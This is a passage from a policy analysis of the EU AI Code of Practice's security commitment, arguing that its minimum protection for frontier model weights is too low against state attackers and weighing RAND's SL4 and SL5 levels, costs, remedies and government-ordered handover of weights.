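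Another defence of the minimum is that a company acting alone cannot stop the strongest states. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5, the level meant to stop them, was not yet possible. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a summary of a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that SL5 could take five years of research and development, and puts most AI companies at SL2 or SL3. A rule that nobody can follow would lead signatories to break it or leave the Code. This is a convincing argument against requiring SL5 now, but not against requiring SL4. RAND's list for SL4 includes measures that a company can start on without a scientific breakthrough, such as banning phones and other devices near the servers, limiting output in hardware and checking the background of investors. Other measures are harder, and METR is right that the level as a whole is not ready to install. It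 would therefore make sense to set a date for SL4 and require progress towards it.

Strict security also slows research. RAND expects SL4 to require significantly greater sacrifices of productivity and convenience than lower levels. SL4 calls for four independent layers of security, compared with two at SL3 and eight at SL5. Researchers might have to wait for approval before moving a checkpoint, or use tools that show them less of what the model is doing. Some of those researchers work on making models safe, so strict security could slow safety research as well as commercial work. However, the experts RAND interviewed disagreed widely about how large these sacrifices would be, and nobody seems to have measured them. In the later *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND expects security and productivity to conflict more sharply for training methods than for weights. A company can put weights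 behind an interface without restricting where its researchers travel or whom they talk to.

Smaller providers would find state-level security hardest to afford. RAND expects a company at SL4 to have a security team that can find unknown software flaws and has experience with state hackers. A start-up with 80 employees probably could not hire such a team, and a universal SL4 rule might leave frontier development to the few largest companies. A better rule would base the requirement on the model's capabilities, as the Code already does for phasing in defences. A small company whose model can automate AI research is as attractive a target as a large company with such a model, and a state would presumably choose the one with weaker defences. If the small company cannot protect the model itself, it could rent space in a data centre that can.

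Some people may think strong protection is pointless because states can get the same capability in other ways. They can fund their own developers, imitate models through distillation, recruit researchers or wait. Waiting works quite well because, according to RAND, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that pace continued, a state could match a model two years later with one eighth of the computing power.

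For a state that already has strong developers, stolen weights therefore mainly save time, and the value of that time depends on the model. A lead of a few months hardly matters for a chatbot that writes better emails, but it could matter a great deal for a model that finds flaws in power grids before their owners can fix them, or that speeds up the development of its successor. The argument is also weaker for states without strong AI companies. North Korea probably could not build a frontier model soon, with or without distillation, but it might be able to run a stolen one if it could get enough chips. If training methods are another route to the same capability, that is a reason to protect them better, which the Code does not specifically require.

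The last defence is that the chapter sets only a minimum. The Georgetown research centre CSET describes it as a "minimum standard of practice", and Measure 6.1 tells signatories to take account of expected attackers and expected capabilities. On this view, a company with a more dangerous model should name stronger attackers. This defence depends on the strict reading of Measure 6.1, which is not settled. Without that reading, the company decides whether to expect an attack by a state. Published policies are not encouraging, since neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind promises in its policy to protect a model with strong hacking abilities against a determined state.

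The minimum is therefore reasonable for a model that has just come within the scope of the commitment. It is too low for models that can automate AI research or carry out serious cyberattacks, because states have the most reason to steal these models and only a disputed phrase in the Code might require companies to defend them against states.

### Proposed remedies

The most direct remedy is to require SL4 for models above a certain level of capability. The March 2025 draft of the Code came close to this, but it tied SL4 to the attackers a company foresaw, so a company could avoid the requirement by foreseeing weaker ones. A trigger based on capability would be harder to avoid, because the signatory has to test its model anyway. Anthropic and Google DeepMind already recommend roughly this level for models that can automate research. Neither has proposed that the EU make it binding, but their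 own recommendations would make it difficult for them to call such a rule unreasonable.

A binding rule would have to give companies time to prepare. At SL4, RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points, which may mean changing how data centres are built. A developer that waits until its model reaches the threshold will be years too late. The rule could require a credible construction plan at a lower tier and the finished defences at the higher one. RAND similarly advises organisations that may need its highest security levels for training methods to plan now for buildings, staff vetting and supplier checks.

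Companies would also need help from governments. RAND lists vetting to government standards among the measures at those levels, and notes that some measures may be impossible without government assistance. An intelligence service can check whether an applicant has contacts with a foreign agency, whereas an employer can at most search public records and call previous managers. A national law authorising such checks could also solve part of the problem with the GDPR, which restricts private companies' use of criminal records.

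Intelligence about attackers would be just as useful. If an agency told a developer that a foreign service was trying to recruit its engineers, the developer could restrict their access before anything happened. Such a warning would also have a legal effect, because the developer could then hardly claim that it did not expect an attack by a state. Some companies might therefore prefer not to ask agencies for this intelligence.

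The forum post on model weights proposes a partnership between government and industry for expertise and money. It argues that companies have too little incentive to pay for SL5 themselves, since much of the harm from a theft would fall on others. In the United States, one government could run such a partnership, but in the EU each member state is responsible for its own national security, and the AI Office has no intelligence service. Mistral AI could turn to the French authorities, but an American company with a data centre in Ireland and researchers in Paris would have to deal with several governments, which might not want to share secrets with each other or with the Office. The drafters could not have solved this in a voluntary code for companies.

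RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes an SL5 data centre design that would protect models that have finished training. The training cluster, where researchers need to change things constantly, would still be a target, and a thief who took a late checkpoint from it would have nearly the same model. Such data centres are therefore most useful for running a model that a developer has moved out of its research environment, such as one offered only to governments. They could also help smaller companies if several companies shared a data centre.

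Other proposals would address the lack of evidence. After the Hugging Face incident, the US congressman Greg Casar called for mandatory disclosure of security incidents and independent testing of models, according to Satter. The AI Office could achieve something similar for the Code's signatories, with little extra effort, if it clearly extended the five-day report to ordinary theft of weights. It would then at least learn of the thefts that developers notice. RAND also considers verification essential to any compliance regime. Without it, an SL4 rule would mostly benefit companies that wrote convincing reports.

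### When a provider's own government wants the weights

Most of the largest developers that have signed the Code are American. Their weights are mostly subject to US law, whatever the companies have promised the EU. A government that wanted a model might not need to steal it, because it could order the company to hand it over.

The Code does not deal with the case where a company's own government legally orders it to hand over a copy of its model weights. Commitment 6 is about unauthorised access, and a company that complies with such an order has arguably authorised the access. The government is not a non-state attacker, and an official with a court order is hard to describe as an insider threat. "Other expected threat actors" could cover the government, but a company would be very unlikely to name its own government as a threat in a document for a foreign regulator.

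The company would still have to assess the risk. A government could run the model without safeguards and use it for cyberattacks, including in Europe, or fail to protect its copy from another state. These are systemic risks under the chapter, and a signatory that knew of the transfer should include them when it judges whether its risks are acceptable. But the AI Office might never learn of the transfer, because an order to hand over a model could well come with a duty of secrecy, and the Code allows redactions that national security laws require.

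The problem would be more acute if Chinese developers joined the Code. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Even if they do not sign, Article 55 of the AI Act applies to Chinese developers that place a systemic-risk model on the EU market. The Commission would have to decide whether security that cannot keep out the provider's own government is "adequate". If it decided that such security is inadequate, it would be difficult to accept American providers without applying the same test to them. European providers face the same problem, since a member state could also make demands on a company in its territory.

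Technical defences offer little protection when a state orders a company to hand over its weights. RAND assumed in most of its analysis that a foreign state was trying to take weights secretly, and it warned that security would be much harder for companies in countries whose intelligence services operate against domestic targets. A company could divide the keys to its weights between offices in two countries, so that neither could decrypt them alone. That might protect the weights from a raid on one data centre, but not from an order to the chief executive, who can usually instruct both offices.

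A government agency that helps secure a developer by vetting its staff, testing its defences and advising on its data centres also learns a lot about how to break in. The forum post that recommends such a partnership acknowledges that government involvement carries risks of its own. The help is probably worth the risk for an American developer facing Chinese hackers, but it would mean that European customers and regulators got their best protection against China from the developer's closer ties with the US government.
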